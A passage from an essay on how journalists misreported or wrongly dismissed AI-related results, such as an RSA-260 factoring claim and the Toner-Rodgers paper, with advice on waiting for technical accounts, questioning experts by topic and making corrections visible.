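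Dismissals of real results deserve more attention than they usually get. Reporters look foolish when they fall for a false breakthrough, but they rarely have to explain why they dismissed a real one. Aaronson complained on 25 November about people who use a trivial flaw, such as a small difference between a written proof and its Lean version, to deny that AI has solved a famous problem. Such discrepancies are worth reporting, but they don't make a machine-checked theorem false. An article that suggests they do is as wrong as one that announces an unproved theorem.

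The Toner-Rodgers case doesn't fit any of these types, because the journalists' summaries matched the paper. Comparing a news story with its source, as Sumner's team did, would not have found the problem.

### What would have helped

Scientific American would have avoided both of its errors about RSA-260 if it had waited six days for the technical account. An editor may consider that too long for a story that millions of people are already discussing. The easiest remedy was to publish everything else on the first day and say that Lu had not explained his method, which would also have prevented both errors.

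Waiting for technical details is less useful in other cases. The companies may not describe their attack on today's encryption for years, and the Toner-Rodgers paper was already a detailed technical account.

**Outside comment** is only as useful as the questions reporters ask. Thomé was probably among the best people to ask about RSA-260, and he gave the magazine a good cost estimate. But the reporter didn't ask him whether Lu could have found the factor by testing primes at random, and a one-sentence answer would have settled the matter. NPR did ask three researchers the right question, but put their correct answer in the ninth paragraph. Acemoglu and Autor could judge the economics in Toner-Rodgers's paper, but the person who raised the alarm about it knew about materials science.

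Reporters should ask about each part of a claim separately, choosing an expert who can judge that part. Someone who can judge whether a lattice attack is practical may not know how much of it the AI discovered.

Visible corrections are the only remedy for mistakes already in print. Schneier marked his addition about P-256 as an edit, and Soghoian noted at the top of his post that he had updated it to include NIST's statement, so readers of either post can tell what changed. Aaronson replaced "called me" with "called my post", a harmless change that readers would know about only from the comments. Scientific American's note is visible and accurate about the sentence it concerns, but it may give the false impression that the editors had checked the rest of the article against Lu's account.

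When a magazine story includes a guess because the developer hasn't replied, the editor could set a reminder to check it once the technical account appears, instead of waiting for complaints to prompt a correction. For RSA-260, that would have meant changing two sentences on 9 September, while the article was already open for editing.
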